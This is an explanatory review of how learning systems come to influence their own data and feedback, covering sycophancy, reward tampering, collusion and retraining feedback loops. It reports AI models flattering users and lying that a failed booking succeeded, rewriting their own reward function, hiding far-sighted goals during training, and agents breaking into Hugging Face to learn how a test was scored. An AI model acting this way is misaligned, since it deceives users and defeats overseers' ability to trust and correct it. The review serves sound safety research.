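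OpenAI's choice of a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is a real example of such selection. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, engineers made many candidates in spring 2025, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

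The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company. The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but OpenAI released the update on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

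Whether someone returns tomorrow depends partly on how today's conversation affected them, so using return rate as the metric rewards influence along the across-step path. A model trained to optimize each response separately could still win the test because of its effect on later visits.

The case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from this selection. People may have returned because the answers were more useful, or because they enjoyed each flattering answer. The inner loop had also changed. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could have taught the model to flatter without any A/B test. OpenAI's leaders also received puzzling emails from users about incredible conversations with ChatGPT in March, before the April update, according to the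 Times report, which The Star (2025) also carried.

In its first statement, which Willison (2025) also quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer A/B test might have exposed some of the harm if the people affected had stopped using ChatGPT. But if they had become more dependent on it, the sycophantic version would have scored even better.

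## When correlation brings the incentive back

A learner can come to favor influencing its data even when no gradient links the influence to its benefit, later rewards carry no weight, and no outer loop selects for results. This can happen when the learner's estimates average over a period in which its policy changed. At any moment, the policy shapes both the learner's most recent actions and its present one, so over the period these tend to match. The policy is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate, and it leads the learner to credit its present action with rewards that its past actions produced.

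### Q-learning on the cooperation test

Krueger and colleagues found this effect in their prisoner's dilemma test, where cooperating lowers an agent's current reward but raises the next one by more. They trained a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. The agent stores the average reward it has received for each action. It picks the action with the higher average, except in one step out of ten, when it picks at random, so it takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time.

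Write m for the probability that the previous action was the same as the current one. Defecting earns −1/2 if the two match and 1/2 if they don't, while cooperating earns 0 or −1. The averages are therefore

defecting: −m/2 + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2 − m,

cooperating: −(1 − m) = m − 1.

Cooperating has the higher average once m exceeds 3/4.

Under a fixed policy, the previous action is independent of the current one, and defecting always averages 1/2 more. If the agent instead prefers each action for half of its training, in long stretches, then m = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives these averages:

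| Period | Average for defecting | Average for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers cooperating | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Agent prefers defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Both periods together | −0.405 | −0.095 |

Defecting is better in each period but worse in the combined data, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Most cooperative actions come from the period when the previous action was usually cooperative too, so they benefit from that earlier cooperation. If the agent could observe its previous action, it could keep separate averages for actions that follow cooperation and actions that follow defection, and defecting would be better in both cases.

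In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Of 30 runs, 10 ended this way, with both averages near −0.07. In the others, the agent learned to defect.

To produce the failure, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and set the first state to "cooperated". Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect.

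Repeating the calculation with unequal periods suggests why. Cooperating has the higher average only if the agent has spent between about 6 and 94 percent of its time preferring it. Below that range, defecting has the higher average, so the agent keeps defecting and never enters the range. At the upper limit, defecting overtakes cooperating and the agent switches to it, but its defections then follow other defections, which lowers their average until cooperating has the higher average again. This would hold the agent near 89 percent cooperation, with both averages near −0.05. The observed −0.07 corresponds to 86 percent cooperation. The calculation ignores the steps just after each switch, when past and present actions usually differ.

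### Whether the cooperation can settle

A theorem about a related class of problems implies that this cooperation lasts only while the policy keeps changing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose rewards depend directly on their policy as well as on their actions. Its main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the player to leave a second, transparent box behind. In the paper's version, if the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, taking only that box gives an average reward of 10p, and taking both gives 10p + 5. Dividing by 10 and subtracting 1 gives p − 1 and p − 1/2, which are the average rewards for cooperating and defecting under a fixed policy in the cooperation test.

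Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if, when an agent follows it, every action the agent takes is the best one available. They prove that an agent that learns action values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it eventually stops choosing actions that look worse. In Newcomb's problem the only such policy is to take both boxes, and in the cooperation test it is to defect.

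The agent in the test never stops exploring, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but similar reasoning does. If the agent settled on cooperating, new data would eventually raise the average for defecting to 0.45, and the agent would switch. But when Krueger and colleagues extended their runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, the cooperation persisted, though they have no proof that it would last forever.

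Whether convergence to defection is desirable depends on the designer's aim. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. An agent that evaluated whole policies would cooperate in the cooperation test, and so exert the influence on later data that the test is meant to detect.

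### Decoupled approval without importance weights

Confounding can also defeat decoupled approval. In the earlier example, the user's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button, and pressing adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. The agent draws its query separately from its action, but both come from the same policy. When that policy changes during training, queries about pressing become more common in the periods when the agent presses more often.

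With the same half-and-half mixture as before, the Q-learning version would see these average scores.

| Period | Query about working | Query about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mostly works | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent mostly presses | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Both periods, unweighted | 1.95 | 9.05 |
| Both periods, weighted | 6 | 5 |

Working is 1 point ahead in each period, but pressing leads by about 7 in the unweighted average. The last row uses *importance weights*, which divide the size of each update by the probability of making that query. For example, while the agent mostly presses, a query about working has probability 0.05 and gets a weight of 20. Each query's estimate then gives equal weight to both periods, so the corruption raises both estimates by the same 5 points.

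A policy gradient doesn't need this extra correction. Its update uses the gradient of log π, which already divides by the query's probability. It also trains on each query under the policy that produced it, instead of keeping a running average across policies.

Uesato and colleagues discovered the problem when they removed the weights from their algorithm. In one experiment, both estimates started at 5, and the estimate for pressing then stayed higher on almost every step. While the agent was pressing, its rare queries about working usually scored 11, so the estimate for working rose. As soon as that estimate exceeded the one for pressing, the agent began to work, the corruption stopped, and queries about working scored only 1. The estimate for working then dropped sharply, and the agent went back to pressing.

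They also ran this version 100 times from random starting estimates. The table adds the result to the earlier comparison, which counted the runs that favored working more than 80 percent of the time.

| Algorithm | Runs that favored working |
|---|---|
| Decoupled, with weights | 98% |
| Decoupled, without weights | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |

Without the weights, the outcome depended on the starting estimates. When Uesato and colleagues set the initial estimates to 0 for working and −1 for pressing, the agent frequently learned to work. If an agent presses only 5 percent of the time, a query about pressing rarely coincides with a press, so queries about pressing return 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for queries about working. Ordinary approval Q-learning lacks this protection because every query about pressing coincides with a press. Decoupling can therefore help even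 without the weights if designers make tampering unlikely at the start.

The weights also seemed to help in the simulated 3D world REALab, though less. On the locked-door task, removing them raised the decoupled agent's tampering rate from 12 to 19 percent of episodes, still below the rate for ordinary approval Q-learning, and cut its average return from 11.9 to 10.2. On the Seek-Avoid task, where tampering was already rare, the rate was 3 percent with the weights and 1 percent without. These are again averages over only two training runs. Even with the weights, the agent tampered more often on the locked-door task than an agent with secure rewards did. Uesato and colleagues suggest that neural networks may make the correction less effective.

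### Separate learners that fall into step

The correlation can also arise between separate learners. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study two Q-learning agents that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each has two dollars and can put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does. But in simulations with g near 2, the agents contributed most of the time, although they had no memory of each other's moves and so could not punish a defection.

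The agents explore independently, but each one's rewards depend on what the other does, so their estimates rise and fall together. While both cooperate, an occasional defection earns a high reward. Once one agent starts to defect regularly, the other soon does too, and the estimate for defecting falls. The agents now rarely cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating barely changes and still reflects the time when both did. Both agents then return to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling* and show that it can also sustain high prices and divided markets among pricing and bidding algorithms that nobody designed to collude.

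For agents that start with identical estimates and learn in very small steps, they prove that coupling is possible only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 this is about 0.67, so even agents that choose at random more than half the time can coordinate. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula because the game has no states for an action to change, so the estimated future value adds the same amount to the target for either action.

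The half-and-half mixture gives the same threshold. Contributing has the higher average when the two players' actions match with probability above 1/g, and solving for the exploration rate gives the formula above. At g = 4/3, contributing costs a player half of what it gives the other, the same ratio as in the cooperation test, and the required match is again 3/4. (*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) points out that the proof relies on both agents exploring equally, and uses simulations to study other cases.)

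Banchio and Mantegazza trace the effect to unequal learning speeds, which arise because an agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. They prove that an algorithm that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns not to play an action that is always worse than another. Importance weights also equalize the speeds. Krueger and colleagues didn't try such weights on the cooperation test, but in the half-and-half mixture the weights would give averages of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, which restores the correct order.

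Krueger and colleagues instead tried context swapping, and no agent cooperated most of the time in any run. Swapping makes a learner's current reward depend on another learner's action rather than on its own last action. The results on spontaneous coupling suggest that swapping might not always be enough, because separate learners can also change their preferences together.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

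More exploration weakens the effect. In the half-and-half calculation for the cooperation test, the effect disappears above an exploration rate of about 0.29. Beyond that rate, the agent takes its preferred action less than 85 percent of the time, and no mixture of the two preferences makes cooperating look better. Banchio and Mantegazza prove the corresponding limit for two learners, but Krueger and colleagues report results only for a rate of 0.1.

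How quickly the policy changes should also matter, though none of these experiments varied it directly. If the agent's preference switched every L steps, m would be 0.905 − 0.81/L, which exceeds 3/4 only when L is at least 6, because with faster switching the previous action too often comes from the opposite preference. If the preference stopped changing, data from the final policy would eventually dominate the averages, and defecting would have the higher average.

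The usual way of forgetting old data doesn't solve the problem. The agents in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations gave each new reward a fixed weight of 0.05, so an estimate mostly reflected the last 20 or so updates. Those updates span about 21 steps for an action that an agent takes 95 percent of the time, but about 400 steps for one it takes 5 percent of the time, which is long enough to include a period when both agents behaved differently.

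A *replay buffer*, which stores past experience for repeated training, might strengthen the effect by combining data from more policies. Nobody has tested this on the cooperation test, and experiments on a related problem suggest the opposite. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term *policy confounding* for misleading correlations that an agent's policy creates between its observations and its rewards. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. A trained agent always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to rely on its location and ignore whether it has the key. If it then starts an episode near the door without the key, it heads for the door anyway.

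In a similar maze task, a DQN agent with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still did well when the researchers forced it off its usual path, but one with a buffer of 10,000 got worse as training went on. Keeping a 10 percent exploration rate fixed the small-buffer agent. In these tasks, the final policy produces the misleading correlation by itself, so data from earlier policies dilute it. In the cooperation test, the correlation appears only when data from several policies are combined. A larger buffer could therefore fix the problem in the maze tasks but cause the one in the cooperation test.

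Reweighting may help with both. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares policy gradients that weight each action by its estimated value with ones that use its *advantage*, the value minus the average for situations the agent treats as alike. The advantage shrinks for common combinations of situation and action and grows for rare ones. Near the door, for example, a randomly acting agent has the key 83 percent of the time. Moving to the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695, so the rarer failure has more effect on training. In three small grid worlds, only the agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as many implementations do, removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and stresses that the method offers no guarantee.

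Recommenders often learn from the logs of several earlier versions. Suppose polarising articles lose clicks today but leave an audience that clicks more next month. If one version showed many such articles, most of their recorded impressions would come from after the audience had changed. They could then have a higher average click rate than other articles, even though any given audience would click on them less. A recommender trained only to predict the next click could learn to prefer them, unless its inputs recorded how the audience had changed or its training weighted each impression by how rarely the version that logged it showed that kind of article.

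## What happens over many rounds of retraining

A stop-gradient limits what a single update rewards. After that update, developers usually deploy the model, collect data that its outputs have affected, and train it again. Over many rounds, the model's influence on its data can grow even if no update rewards that influence.

### Repeated risk minimization

Perdomo and colleagues call the simplest form of this process *repeated risk minimization*. In each round, developers gather the data that the current model θₜ brings about and fit the next model fully to them:

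θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes L(θ, D(θₜ)).

Each round of retraining holds the data fixed while θ varies, so every round contains a stop-gradient. The model stops changing only when it is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data that result from deploying it produces the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if ε < γ/β.

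- ε is an upper limit on how far the data shift when the parameters move by one unit.
- β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or the slowest rate at which its slope changes as the parameters move.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. The models that best fit the two sets of data are then at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model. If it is 0.9, reducing that distance to a tenth can take 22 rounds.

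For the loss ½(z − θ)², β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. In the earlier example where the outcome averages εθ, retraining with ε = ½ takes θ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With ε = 2, θ doubles every round.

This guarantee requires curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining moves the model's parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

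Smaller updates prevent some failures. Suppose a warning leads people to prevent the event, so that a forecast of q produces a frequency of f(q) = 1 − q. Full retraining moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0.2 and back forever. If each round moves the forecast only halfway to the latest frequency, it reaches the fixed point of 0.5 after one round.

Even when retraining converges, it can amplify a pattern in the data. Suppose a lender predicts a 50 percent default rate for everyone, and 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another then default. Higher predicted risk brings higher interest rates, which lead to more defaults, so each point a prediction moves above or below 50 shifts the actual default rate by 0.3 points in the same direction. After one round of retraining, the lender predicts 60 and 40 percent, and the actual default rates become 63 and 37 percent. With further rounds, predicted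 and actual rates both settle at about 64.3 and 35.7 percent. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to almost 29, although each update only fits the predictions to the gap already in the data. The example has the same mathematical form as a biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues analyze.

### Drift without an incentive

If the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast, a tiny difference at the start can decide where retraining ends. Suppose the probability of a bank run is

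f(q) = 3q² − 2q³

when the forecaster reports q. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, a run is less likely than the forecast implies, and above 0.5 it is more likely. The slope of f is 1.5 at the middle fixed point, so the convergence condition fails, and retraining moves away from 0.5 in either direction.

The table shows the reports of two forecasters, one that retrains fully on the latest frequency and one that fits the average of all past frequencies.

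| Round | Latest data, starting at 0.51 | Latest data, starting at 0.49 | All past data, starting at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| 6 | 0.612 | 0.388 | 0.529 |
| 8 | 0.739 | 0.261 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.537 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.540 |

A forecaster that starts at 0.51 makes the run practically certain within 12 rounds, and one that starts at 0.49 makes it practically impossible. In both cases the expected loss falls from about 0.25 to almost 0, because the outcome becomes predictable. But each update only moved the report to the frequency that the previous report had produced, and none rewarded the forecaster for making the outcome predictable.

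Chance could determine which of the two endings occurs. If each round's frequency were measured on 1,000 cases, it would typically be off by about 0.016, which is more than the difference between 0.51 and 0.5.

Training on all past data only slows the drift. The report would still pass 0.9, but after roughly 3,500 rounds instead of 10. Farina and Perdomo, whose stability theorem covers retraining on the full history, conclude that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, in which a model keeps changing because it never fits the data it brings about. Their theorem doesn't limit how far the data move before the model fits them, and in this example the outcome goes from even odds to certain.

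The full gradient leads to the same place. For this f and squared error, its two parts are

output term = 2q(1 − q)(1 − 2q),

data term = 6q(1 − q)(1 − 2q).

The full gradient is therefore four times the output term at every q, so a forecaster that followed it with a quarter of the step size would give the same reports as a forecaster with a stop-gradient. Only the first has an incentive to make the run certain, but an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behavior.

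A tester can distinguish the stop-gradient forecaster from the full-gradient forecaster only by changing how the world responds. With f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, the stop-gradient forecaster ends at 0.4 and the full-gradient forecaster at 0. Krueger and colleagues designed their unit tests on the same principle.

### Why costly influence tends to disappear

In the bank-run example, the forecaster influences the event without sacrificing accuracy, since the report that best fits the latest data also pushes the event further. Demski's argument in *Partial Agency* instead concerns a learner that answers one question less accurately to make a later one easier.

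A predictor that weights several patterns by their past accuracy illustrates the argument. Suppose one pattern, the manipulator, gives slightly worse answers to odd-numbered questions, which makes the even-numbered ones easy. Another pattern, the free rider, answers the odd-numbered questions normally and also takes advantage of the easy ones. If the manipulator's log score is 0.1 worse on each odd-numbered question, its weight relative to the free rider's shrinks by about 10 percent with every pair of questions. Even if the manipulator starts with 99 times as much weight, the two have about equal weight after 46 pairs. The manipulation stops once the manipulator has too little weight to affect the predictor's answers.

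The size of the later benefit doesn't matter, because both patterns receive it. Reinforcement learning that counts later rewards, however, credits them to the earlier action that made them possible.

Rohin Shah suggested in the comments that the effect arises because supervised learning treats its examples as independent. Demski replied that the free-rider argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that makes no such assumption. The argument is looser for neural networks, because the patterns in them aren't separate hypotheses with their own weights, and Demski asked whether anyone could formalize it.

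The argument also assumes that making later questions easier worsens a pattern's current answers. If it doesn't, free riders have no advantage over that pattern, and training neither favors the influence nor removes it.

### Models with goals of their own

Several replies to the essay concern a trained network that contains an *inner optimizer*, a part that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal. In Wei Dai's objection about overwriting the stored loss, the goal is a low number in the memory location that holds the loss. Such a model would answer a wide range of questions well, because good answers lower that number, until it understood its computer well enough to exploit a software flaw and change the number directly.

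This would be influence along the within-step path, so the free-rider argument doesn't apply. Ordinary training might not correct it either, because if a model overwrote the stored answer to match its own output, the loss and its gradient would both be zero.

One commenter, who doubted that training would favor such a complicated goal, compared training to evolution, which gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. Wei Dai answered that simpler goals would fit varied training data less well, so further training might replace them. Someone else described how a model's goal could change if it keeps learning after deployment. The concepts "accurate answer" and "value stored in this memory location" always match, so a goal attached to the first might transfer to the second. Demski accepted that short-sightedness alone doesn't rule out manipulation of the current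 answer.

Evan Hubinger replied that a far-sighted agent can look short-sighted during training, for instance if it is deceptive. Hubinger also thought that far-sighted agents might be simpler for a learning process to find. Demski responded that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators eventually lose. This argument works for agents that manipulate during training, but not for an agent that waits until training is over, because training never penalizes it.

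Demski's essay also concedes that free riders may be unable to displace an inner optimizer, because the optimizer's successes strengthen one coherent structure and few other patterns contain enough information to exploit its strategy. The free-rider argument is therefore less convincing for capable learners than for simple ones.

Experiments show that language models can try to influence their feedback in ways that training never directly rewarded. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without ever having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behavior nor training for harmlessness eliminated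 it. The review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

More realistic training can have wider effects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a result Anthropic published in 2025, in which models that learned to exploit coding tasks in a production training setup later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same misalignment outside a production setup (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

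In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In both the Denison and Anthropic experiments, training had already rewarded some form of cheating, and the models extended it. This suggests that adding a stop-gradient or a short horizon late in training may leave earlier habits in place. The evidence is mixed, since MONA's myopic training removed an established hack from the agent in Camera Dropbox, though that agent was far simpler than a language model. The two experiments also don't show that a model would seek influence if training had blocked the reward for it from the start.

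### Recommenders and repeated user feedback

Recommenders have long been retrained on data that earlier versions influenced. Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender shifted its users' interests as training continued, even with the path across steps cut. The bank-run forecaster similarly influences the bank run by fitting the latest data.

Feedback loops can also distort a model's data without changing the people it makes predictions about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes loops that change people's characteristics or outcomes from loops in which earlier predictions determine which cases enter the training data. For example, a lender that rejects every applicant it considers risky never finds out which of them would have repaid. According to the review, such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

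With language models, the outcome depends heavily on whether the within-step path is open. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a team led by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected new conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated ones.

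Conversations lasted one or two turns, and each began with a new simulated user, so the model couldn't benefit from changing a user's views for a later conversation. But it could benefit from any effect an answer had on that answer's rating and, in two-turn conversations, on the next rating too.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In simulated therapy conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted approval for them. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

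This can happen even when only a few users are vulnerable. When 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly differed from the original model's.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

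The simulated users rated answers the same way in every round, and updates directly rewarded answers that exploited this way of rating, so the growth in harmful behavior was not the kind of drift seen in the bank-run example. Longer conversations of up to ten turns didn't clearly make the behavior worse, but training was unstable at that length, so this result is weak evidence about whether longer horizons add danger. The study used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic.

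A later paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), examines a milder problem. It proves that preference training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest reward scores. For example, if 30 percent of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, but 50 percent of its highest-scoring answers do, training towards high scores increases agreement. In the paper's experiments, this imbalance predicted the direction in which a model's behavior changed.

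However, a sycophantic model may not have learned sycophancy from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. In one set of human preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But researchers have found sycophancy in some models before any preference training, though this result didn't replicate on OpenAI's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds a slight lean towards sycophancy even in some training sets of worked examples, including grade-school mathematics. To establish that feedback caused the behavior, researchers need to compare training stages or change the feedback.

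### Models trained on their own outputs

Drift without an incentive also occurs when a model learns from its own outputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze a process with four steps:

1. The model generates several candidates.
2. A user picks one, with better odds for candidates that match the user's current tastes.
3. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs.
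4. Users' tastes move towards what the new model typically produces.

Imitation gives the model no credit for changing users' tastes, which removes the incentive that runs across steps. Users' choices still favor what they like at the moment.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of image, A and B. It starts with 51 percent A, and users at first like both equally. Let w be the users' taste for A minus their taste for B, which can range from −1 to 1. When choosing between an A and a B, users pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ). After each round, w moves halfway towards the difference between A's and B's shares of the model's output. If users always choose between two candidates, A's share reaches 66 percent after 10 rounds, 97 percent after 15 and 99.7 percent after 17. Users' tastes also shift towards A, although nothing in the training rewarded the model for changing them.

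Wei and colleagues call this *winner lock-in*. They prove that if an output has a large enough initial advantage, both in the model and in users' tastes, it eventually takes over completely. They cite some support for the assumption that tastes shift, namely evidence that people who write with a biased AI assistant change their opinions on the topic.

Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source prevents lock-in. The system then provably has a single resting point, which it reaches from any start. In the two-image example, suppose the outside data contain equal numbers of A and B. If the outside data make up at least a third of each round's training data, the shares of A and B return to 50 percent each. If the outside data make up only a fifth, A settles at about 83 percent. Experiments with image generators and GPT-2, a small language model, supported the theory.

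This remedy weakens the loop itself, which a stop-gradient can't do. It depends on finding outside data that the model hasn't influenced, which becomes harder as models produce more of the available text and images. The choice of data also affects where users' tastes end up. Wei and colleagues deliberately use this effect in a method that selects the cheapest data mixture that preserves a given level of diversity.

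### Reward models refitted between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers usually freeze it while they train the language model, just as they freeze a target network between updates. The language model can't change the frozen reward model, but it can find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong, a problem called *overoptimization*.

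In iterated training, developers then collect preferences on the new model's answers, refit the reward model and start another round. The language model's answers thus affect its next reward model, though no gradient flows along that path. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process with small open models. A larger model replaced the human judges, and its preferences counted as correct.

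Overoptimization shrank from round to round because the new comparisons exposed the errors that the language model had exploited. But improvements tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did much better than those trained only on the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer, because training that continued from the latest version often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

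The exploitation could shrink in this experiment because the language model could not change its judge. Wolf and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so each refit brought the reward model closer to a fixed standard. Human judges can be misled or persuaded, as the simulated users were in Williams and colleagues' experiments. If an answer misleads a human judge into approving it, the new comparisons record that approval as a genuine preference, and the refitted reward model rewards the same tactic in the next round.
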